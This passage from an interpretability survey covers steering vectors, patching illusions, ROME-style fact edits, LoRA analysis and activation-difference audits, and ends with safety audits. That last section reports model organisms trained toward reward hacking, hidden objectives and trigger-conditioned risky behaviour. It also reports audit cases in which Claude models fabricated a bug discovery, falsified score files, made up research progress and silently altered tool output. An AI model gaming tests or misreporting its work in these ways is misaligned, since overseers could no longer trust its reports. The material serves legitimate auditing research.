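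In these equal-length comparisons, only the vector for the task worked in Llama, but in Qwen three other structured vectors worked about as well as the task's vector, including one for a different task. Anyone who had tested only the first row would probably have concluded that Qwen's vector represents the past tense. A possible explanation for the Qwen result is that the wrong answer came from the same set of outputs as the right one, so both were past-tense forms. A vector could then raise the score by weakening the influence of the misleading examples, without containing any information about tense.

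The size ratios partly reflect where Shih and colleagues added the vectors. They built the vectors from attention heads in layers 13 to 18 but added them after layers 7 and 8, before those heads had run. The natural change might be larger at a later layer, and copying it might work better there. So the experiment shows that these vectors don't work by restoring the model's natural state at the layer where they were added, but it doesn't rule out such a state at other layers.

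In another test on 14 vectors, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. The effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama, which is some evidence against a quick conversion. But if the intervening layers had already changed the vector, subtracting the original would be a new edit of the same enormous size. Equally large comparison vectors also began to affect the answers well before those depths, so a surviving effect would be hard to interpret too.

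### Opening a pathway the model doesn't normally use

Using natural values doesn't remove the problem. In subspace patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt but sets the activation's coordinate along a direction to its value on another prompt. If v has length 1, and p_A and p_B are the activations' coordinates along v on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

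If the output changes to match prompt A, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the information that differs between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues found that this can be an illusion, and their simplest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first hidden unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output even though the network never uses v to carry its input to the output. The two inputs differ along v only because of the first unit, and the patch transfers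 part of that difference to the second unit, which changes the output.

Ablating the direction produces the same illusion. Setting the coordinate along v to zero turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Both adding and removing the direction therefore suggest that it carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off just before naming the person John gives something to, the model correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model uses the order of the names and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. This MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find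 a direction whose patch makes the model behave as if the names were in the other order. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
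| Only the part that later weights can use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the query matrices of three attention heads known to copy the name. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction fails both because most of its effect depends on a part of the direction that the model can't use, and patching the whole MLP activation doesn't reproduce the effect.

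In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also overlap with the null space. In the three-unit network, removing the null-space part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine would fail the test.

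However, the calculation keeps the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along the subspace it spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe, requires rescaling it to length 1, which makes the output exactly 5. The same happens for the illusory direction, because the output weights of a single-output network respond to only one direction. The three-unit network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels "illusory" and "genuine" are arbitrary in this network, since rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the genuine one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

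Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction shifted the log-odds by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to an answer, and that three with this effect would together change it. Someone who counted only changed answers wouldn't have been misled here, but steering studies often report only shifts in probability.

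In a second experiment, on factual questions, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only mean "return the other prompt's answer", and that it should be tested on facts outside its training data. This criticism of that experiment is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates.

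An ordinary steering vector can also activate a pathway that natural inputs don't use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an invented network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. One of these units outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ when that value is positive, and zero otherwise. The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit is never active on natural inputs. The steering vector is the class A mean minus the class B mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input raises the unit to 0.5 while the other two stay at zero. The network then outputs A because of a unit that plays no part in recognising natural class A inputs. In an extended version of the network, the same edit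 produces A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

It is harder to say how often this happens in real models, because nobody knows all the pathways in advance. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. When the pathways drove neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun task came mainly through the planted pathways.

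Checking that the edited activation lies close to natural ones did not reveal which interventions succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures identified these interventions with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5. They tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen's test holds each later neuron within its range in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. For pathways in which only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

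In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, and at most 0.2% of those that added a difference in means at up to five times its length. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where the test flagged about 30% of DAS's successes on a verb-agreement task when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most obvious directions. Some of the unflagged interventions may have used unusual combinations of neurons, since the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways of that kind. On this evidence, vectors optimised for their effects deserve more suspicion than differences in means.

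### Changing the answer or only the words

A vector can also change an answer just by making certain words more likely. For example, the last-layer vector from Sinii and colleagues worked largely by promoting "To". Scores that count words can't detect this. Venkatesh and Kurapath's politeness score depends partly on polite marker words, so a vector that only promoted "please" could be mistaken for a politeness vector. Similarly, vectors that seem to make a model less aware of being evaluated may only make it less likely to mention evaluation.

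One way to separate the two is to change which output counts as correct. Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 relative to label 1 when label 0 is right, and g₁ the same quantity when label 1 is right. They split the effect into two parts:

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

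S is positive if the vector pushes towards whichever label is right, while T measures the push towards a particular label regardless of which is right. S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, and T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. By these figures, Qwen's vectors pushed towards label 1 on average under both assignments. Llama's pushed towards label 0 when it was wrong and had almost no effect when it was right. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. S became more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs that the models had solved under both assignments.

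The vectors therefore don't act as a general signal for the correct answer. They might still represent something like "translate into Spanish", which wouldn't help in choosing between two labels. The test also doesn't show that the original effect was just a preference for words. When Shih and colleagues added the vectors only after the last block, where the vectors could act directly on the word scores, the effects were −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama. The later layers must therefore contribute to the original effect, though their contribution could also be a preference for certain words.

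Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal value for this bit, left the written text alone, and checked the next state the model wrote. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A fixed preference for some words can't explain this, because the same edit has to favour different words after different moves.

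A function vector for the first version of this task produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, but this does not establish that it changes the same bit as the successful edit. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that Shih and colleagues had edited. The vector may change that bit through later layers, or work in some other way.

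### Controls and the errors they catch

| Control | Error it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random and structured vectors of equal length | Crediting the vector's meaning with an effect that other strong pushes also have | A specific effect that works in an unnatural way, as may be the case in Llama |
| A range of doses, including zero | An effect that exists only at extreme strengths, or a score that steering doesn't move | Two vectors that act alike at every dose |
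| Natural activation sizes | Mistaking a forced state for one the model normally reaches | Natural-sized edits that open an unused pathway |
| Remapped outputs | Mistaking a preference for words or labels for a change in the underlying answer | A task representation that doesn't help with the new labels |
| Held-out contexts | Directions fitted to a few examples, and side effects that appear only elsewhere | Unused pathways that work equally well on new prompts |
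| Both adding and removing the vector | Vectors that can cause a behaviour the model normally produces by other means | Illusory directions like the one in the three-unit network |

The Qwen results show why the common comparison with a random vector isn't enough. The random vector scored well below the function vector, and only comparisons with structured vectors revealed that the effect wasn't specific to the task. Good vectors to compare against are a vector for a different task and the natural difference between two prompts, both rescaled to the length of the vector under test.

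If removing a direction from ordinary runs changes nothing, the model may not use it, or other components may compensate for the loss. Subtracting a fixed vector also differs from setting the coordinate along it to zero, because a large vector can push the coordinate far past zero. For a direction inside an MLP, two more patches are worth running, one with only the part of the direction that the output weights can use and one with the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues identified their illusory direction this way.

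## Reading weight edits and fine-tuning changes

A steering vector stops acting when the researcher stops adding it, but a change to the weights stays in the model. The simplest such change adds u kᵀ, the product of a column vector and a row vector, to a weight matrix W. This is called a rank-one edit. For an input x, the edited matrix gives

(W + u kᵀ) x = W x + u (k · x)

The edit therefore adds (k · x)u to the matrix's usual output, so it is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input x. If k · x is zero, the edit does nothing, and if it is negative, the edit subtracts a multiple of u. We can read what the edit writes from u and when it writes it from k, but we still have to run the model to find out what the later layers do with u. *Why Steering Works* (2026), which seeks a common account of steering and fine-tuning, also covers changes to a layer's bias. A bias change has no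 k, so it is an ordinary steering vector that the model always adds.

### One factual edit, step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which uses this formula to change a single fact. For example, to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP in the middle of the network. The matrix's input is a list of neuron activations, which Meng and colleagues call a key, and its output is a value that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

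1. The researcher computes the Space Needle's key, k*, by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of the name over 50 short, random beginnings.
2. Gradient descent then finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the prompt asks for the tower's location. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. The edit uses k = C⁻¹k* and u = (v* − W k*) / (k · k*), where C records how large the neuron activations tend to be, alone and together, on Wikipedia text.

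For the input k*, the denominator cancels and the edited matrix outputs exactly v*. Other inputs receive some fraction of the change. C⁻¹k* has the smallest mean squared effect on the Wikipedia text of all the vectors that give the Space Needle its full change. To see why this matters, suppose there are only two neurons, k* = (10, 2), and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table gives the fraction of the change that each text receives.

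| Text | Neuron activations | Using k* itself | Using C⁻¹k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (10, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| A similar tower | (10, 1.5) | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated text | (10, 0) | 0.96 | 0.2 |

The first neuron is very active on all three texts, so a plain dot product hardly distinguishes them. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces that neuron's weight, but the similar tower still receives most of the change. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that ROME's new values in Llama 2 7B were significantly longer than the old ones, so even a partial match may add a lot.

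In tests on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answer should stay the same, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

The formula implies a limitation that these tests don't cover. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so the key at the end of "Space Needle" can't depend on the question that follows. The edit writes the same vector whether the question is about the tower's location or its designer, and only the later layers can restrict the change to location. The edit also works in only one direction. In "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the", the subject hasn't appeared yet, so there is no matching key. Meng and colleagues note that changing this statement requires a second edit.

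### Reading an update without the edited prompt

Projecting u onto the vocabulary shows which tokens the edit promotes directly. For the Space Needle edit, "Paris" needn't be among them, because gradient descent optimized v* for its effect after many more layers, including attention heads that carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

Projecting the edited matrix itself is less informative. Column i, which belongs to neuron i, changes from w_i to w_i + k_i u, so every neuron's token scores shift along the same pattern. The shift is usually small and could be hard to see among the original scores. Subtracting the original matrix first isolates u.

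The entries of k correspond to neurons, so the unembedding doesn't apply to them. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) instead compares the update with the keys of candidate subjects. Every row of a ROME update is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, so someone who has the update can test which subject it matches.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, recovered each edit's new answer without using the original matrix. They collected 600 matrices edited by ROME and trained the other weights in the same layer to output the new answer in response to a fixed, meaningless input. On new edits, the method recovered the new answer in 91 to 99% of cases across four models, and it did nearly as well on kinds of fact missing from the training set. They attribute this accuracy mainly to overfitting, since editing makes the new answer unusually probable.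 The edited weights therefore contain the answer, but extracting it required training on many known edits.

They also tried to undo edits by splitting the edited matrix into its singular components and deleting the largest ones. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity of 0.98). Deleting the 11 largest restored the model's original next token for 94.5% of edits. The best results were 80% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B, where the update was less concentrated in the largest components. Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. At the best setting for Llama, only about 6% of the edits still produced the new answer.

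### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can pass the usual tests and still give the old answer to some prompts. Xie, Cao and colleagues call this superficial editing and use the logit lens to study it in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (ACL 2025). After they edited a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president, it completed "The President of the United States is" correctly. When they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before that prompt, the model answered Biden again.

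They tested seven editing methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using three kinds of prefix: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, or a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | New answer on the editing prompt | Old answer after summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
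| MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers | 100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These percentages overstate how often a typical edit fails, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer with at least one of three editing methods. The table still shows that a perfect score on the editing prompt is a poor guide to performance on these harder prompts.

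They projected intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary to find where the old answer returns. At the last token of the subject, the prefix made the new answer less probable in the early layers, though it still ranked above the old answer. At the end of the prompt, MLPs lowered the old answer's projected probability, while some late attention layers raised it sharply. They then switched off the attention heads whose output gave the old answer a projected probability above 10%. In Llama edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's actual probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. Results were similar for the other models and for MEMIT.

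The logit lens therefore found heads that matter, which is plausible for heads so close to the output. But the old answer remained more probable than the new one in all three models, by 6 to 19 points on average, so these heads are only part of the mechanism.

Xie and colleagues also claim that the heads encode the original knowledge. They split each head's output matrix into singular vectors, picked the 5% that contributed most to the old answer, and decoded their sum. For one head, the old answer was among the top five tokens in 64% of cases and the new answer in 5%. This result is partly circular because they selected the vectors for their contribution to the old answer. A simpler explanation is that the heads copy the old answer from the prefix, since all three kinds of prefix are about the old answer and two state it outright. Using a third answer in the prefix, one that was neither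 the model's original answer nor the edited one, would help separate copying from recall.

### Consequences that an edit doesn't reach

When one fact changes, others should often change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for these consequences. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table illustrates four of their six tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The accuracies are ROME's averages on GPT-2 XL over the whole benchmark.

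| What should hold after the edit | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% |
| Facts reached through the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Facts reached from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same | 37.6% |

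The formula for a rank-one edit helps explain these failures. A question about the new sibling doesn't begin with Prince's name, so the key doesn't match and the edit adds little. In the last row, the key matches whenever a prompt names Prince, so the edit also changes answers that should stay the same. The model answered all the questions in that row correctly before the edit, but got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards. By contrast, edits carried over to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 87% accuracy in every setting, presumably because the keys for those names are similar.

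The formula doesn't explain why questions like the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records, which never names Prince, succeeded over a third of the time. Some of these successes may come from generous scoring, which accepted the right answer anywhere in 20 generated tokens.

Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing. Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This method outperformed ROME by more than 10 points on a 20-billion-parameter model and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the comparison shows that LLaMA could draw many of these conclusions with the fact in its prompt. The edit did not make the fact usable in later computations in the same way.

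Later work points to the same difference between similarity and logic. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between the model's representations. The problem is still open. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites a new method that predicts ripple effects from how entangled the representations are.

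*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it. Its evidence is a single mask that switches off the same subset of the edited weights for every fact. The mask reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones, by removing excessive attention in later layers. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to need this mechanism. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) similarly argues that editing's apparent success relies on shortcuts.

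Suppression explains how the old answer can return, but the edit may still damage related knowledge. When Cohen and colleagues examined ROME's failures, the model gave the original answer in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or avoided answering.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored the original activations at one place and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. On average, restoring MLP outputs recovered the most probability in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Edits also worked best there, which the researchers took as evidence that the model stores facts in those MLPs.

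Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should succeed most where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

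The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the final one. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the final layer's failures, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points, so their conclusion doesn't depend on ROME's near-perfect scores.

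An edit at one layer may override information that the model gathers at others. This fits the algebra of the residual stream, since a strong enough vector can change the answer from many layers. A successful edit therefore shows that the model responds to a change at that place, but not that the original fact was stored there. The 2026 evidence for suppression also supports this view.

Locations also transfer poorly between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models. Function vectors are built from attention heads found by a similar localization method. Many models showed no improvement, even after extensive tuning.

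### Fine-tuning as a sum of conditional vectors

Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), limits the change to each matrix to a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If b_i is a column of B and a_i the matching row of A, then

BA x = b₁(a₁ · x) + … + b_r(a_r · x)

The update BA is a sum of r rank-one edits, each a column of B times a row of A. Interpreting these edits one at a time is unreliable because many pairs of matrices have the same product. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible M, can change every column and row but leaves the model the same. Singular value decomposition avoids this ambiguity. It writes BA as a sum of σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, where the left vectors u_i are the directions the update writes and the right vectors v_i are the input directions it responds to. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in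 LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses the leading right vectors to look for hidden concepts in updates to image generators. *W2T* (2026) treats the update's weights as data from which another model can learn what the update does.

A fine-tuning update that could use many directions may use only one. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used rank-64 LoRA in a single MLP to train Gemma 3 12B to choose risky or safe options without labelling them as such. The model could then describe its own attitude to risk. They recorded the vectors that the LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of vectors had cosine similarities close to 1 or −1, so the update worked along one direction even on unrelated text, though its strength and sign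 could vary. Adding the average direction as an ordinary steering vector reproduced some of the same behaviour. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this analysis to models trained to write insecure code.

The vocabulary projection worked for some of these vectors. The vector for safe choices decoded to "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. Vectors from two other tasks, in which the model had to work out the identity of a hidden city or function, did not decode to recognisable words. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly for the hidden functions, and vectors trained from different random seeds had low cosine similarity to each other, so even a vector that decodes to readable words might not be the only solution.

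A single vector can't always match full fine-tuning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors matched full fine-tuning on mathematics for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. This is some evidence that the gap came from changes that depend on the input.

A fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. They added it to the last token of every prompt, and it still worked almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. When they replaced the last token's attention queries with the unsteered ones, the effect of the trigger disappeared. The vector seems to make the last token attend to the trigger if there is one. So behaviour can be conditional even when the weights contain no condition, and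 an auditor who tested the vector only without the trigger would miss what it does.

### Reading the difference between two models

Comparing activations avoids having to interpret every changed matrix. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed

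δ_j = E[h_tuned,j − h_base,j]

at the middle layer. If fine-tuning had changed only one matrix, by ΔW, the average difference in that matrix's output would be ΔW E[x]. The method therefore finds changes that are present on average text but, like the Jacobian lens, mostly loses those that depend on a rare input. By design, a ROME edit has little effect on average text, so this method would probably miss it.

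They read δ_j with the logit lens, with Patchscope, and by steering the tuned model with it on everyday requests. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs and records which word the model writes next. It runs the later layers, and it gave better results than the logit lens. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a request for a joke about a barista into text about a "cozy cat coffee".

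They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that researchers had trained to have a flaw or secret, such as false beliefs about baking, a habit of giving bad medical advice, or a hidden word in a guessing game. At the best position, 20 to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data. AI agents based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. Some agents saw the token lists and steered texts, while others could only question the original and fine-tuned versions of each model.

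| Evidence available to the agent | Identified the broad topic or aim | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

For these models, the activation differences were far more useful than extra questions, except in the guessing game, where questioning worked well because the models openly described the game. The approach identifies the topic more reliably than the details. Even the best agent missed most of the details for 70% of the models.

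The differences also affect what the tuned models do. In three smaller models, Minder and colleagues replaced each tuned activation's component along δ_j with its value in the original model. The tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, while two of the three predicted ordinary text better. This suggests overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time.

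Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, as this explanation predicts. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened them significantly. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker training may explain part of the reduction.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left much weaker traces. Specialising a model for a broader field left partly detectable traces, and training a model to be a chat assistant left few or none. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic substitutes for models that acquire a behaviour during ordinary training. They recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible to the narrow training set, provided the model still learns the intended behaviour.

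## What each reading finds and misses in a safety audit

An auditor with no particular suspicion first needs ideas about what a model might be hiding, and then has to test whether they are true. These tasks require different things from a tool. A tool that suggests ten hidden behaviours is very useful even if only one is real, because a few experiments can rule out the other nine. But a tool used to test those ideas would do harm if it seemed to confirm all ten.

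To measure either ability, researchers need models whose hidden flaws they already know. They therefore train model organisms, which are models deliberately given such a flaw, and check which tools reveal the flaw.

### Traces of a hidden objective

During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes tests on a model organism that exploits supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and hides this. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation tends to promote across many contexts, at the start of the model's answers. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 tokens in the workspace layers, their name for the middle and later layers where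 the lens usually gives readable lists.

Some prompts touched on one of the biases (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), some asked the model about itself, and some were neutral (such as "What is 17 times 23?"). The two words appeared on all three kinds, most often on those that touched on a bias. They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, applied to the model organism at the same positions, gave neither word.

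A multiplication question has nothing to do with reward models, so the lens found something that isn't in the text. An auditor might not have noticed it, though. Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count, and most of the words on the list, such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", are unremarkable at the start of an assistant's answer. "Bias" could also suggest a model trained to avoid prejudice. Comparing the list with the baseline's would make the two words stand out, but auditors don't always have a clean baseline. They would also have to work out that the model exploits the biases and hides this, which isn't clear from the words alone.

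Nanda was very impressed by this result, because many researchers had originally taken a while to discover the objective. But he warns that training a model organism can make it represent its narrow training topic all the time, as Minder and colleagues found in narrowly fine-tuned models. A flaw that a model acquired during ordinary training might therefore be much harder to see.

### Traces at four stages of training

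The other model organism learned reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score, for example by tampering with a test instead of writing code that passes it. Gurnee and colleagues had copies of the model from different stages of its training, so they could check when the traces appeared. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code should pass. For each prompt, they counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants were among the lens's top ten tokens in the workspace layers. The table describes the counts at the first token of the answer, which they forced to be "I".

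| Checkpoint | Training and behaviour | Deception words |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Supervised training only, with nothing about reward hacking | Almost none |
| After documents | Fine-tuning on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat at coding tasks | Already substantial |
| After coding practice | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, after which the model often cheats and misbehaves more broadly | Highest |
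| After safety training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, after which the model behaves well in chat but not when working as a coding agent | Lower, but still present |

One example prompt is a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers. The baseline's list contains "code", "request" and "prompt", while the lists from the other three checkpoints contain words such as "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately".

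The lens may partly be detecting the subject of the documents rather than an intent to deceive the user, because the words were already common after the model had only read about cheating. The increase after coding practice is better evidence of a disposition, since by then the model had learned to cheat. A good control would be a model trained on documents that present the same tricks as mistakes for reviewers to catch. If the lens showed the same words in that model and it didn't cheat, the words would be a poor warning sign.

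The result also depended on where Gurnee and colleagues looked. The counts were lower over the first 20 tokens the model wrote freely, and the lens showed nothing at any stage on prompts unrelated to code. An auditor who had tried only general conversation would have cleared all four checkpoints. Nanda was less impressed by this experiment than by the previous one, and suspects broad misalignment of this kind is fairly easy to detect.

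### Words that appear before the model acts

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on transcripts from audits of production models, where nobody has planted a flaw. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and an auditing agent returned invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results and reported made-up research progress. The lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" over the invented results, which suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). From the transcript alone, a reader might suspect that it was protecting the company. Nanda wouldn't have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript, and he regards the case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

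In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens gave "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. The transcript already shows this misconduct, but the lens can help an investigator find when the model decided on it.

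In a third transcript from the same audit, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The lens gave "secret" just after the wrong value appeared, which fits a decision to conceal the change. But it had already given "hiding" when the model called the tool, before there was anything to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute that word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Someone who saw only "hiding" and the missing disclosure could easily have reported that the model had planned the concealment.

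The researchers chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how often "fake" or "hiding" appears in innocent transcripts. That rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use such words as an alarm.

### Checking claims with an auditing agent

Reading token lists by hand takes too long for large audits, so developers increasingly leave the work to AI agents. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, an SAE and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) as tools for such an agent. An NLA is a pair of language models trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description.

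NLAs can express phrases and relations that a list of single tokens can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that NLAs helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in Opus 4.6 before its release. But the training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately and doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that generate free text can make claims with no basis in the activation.

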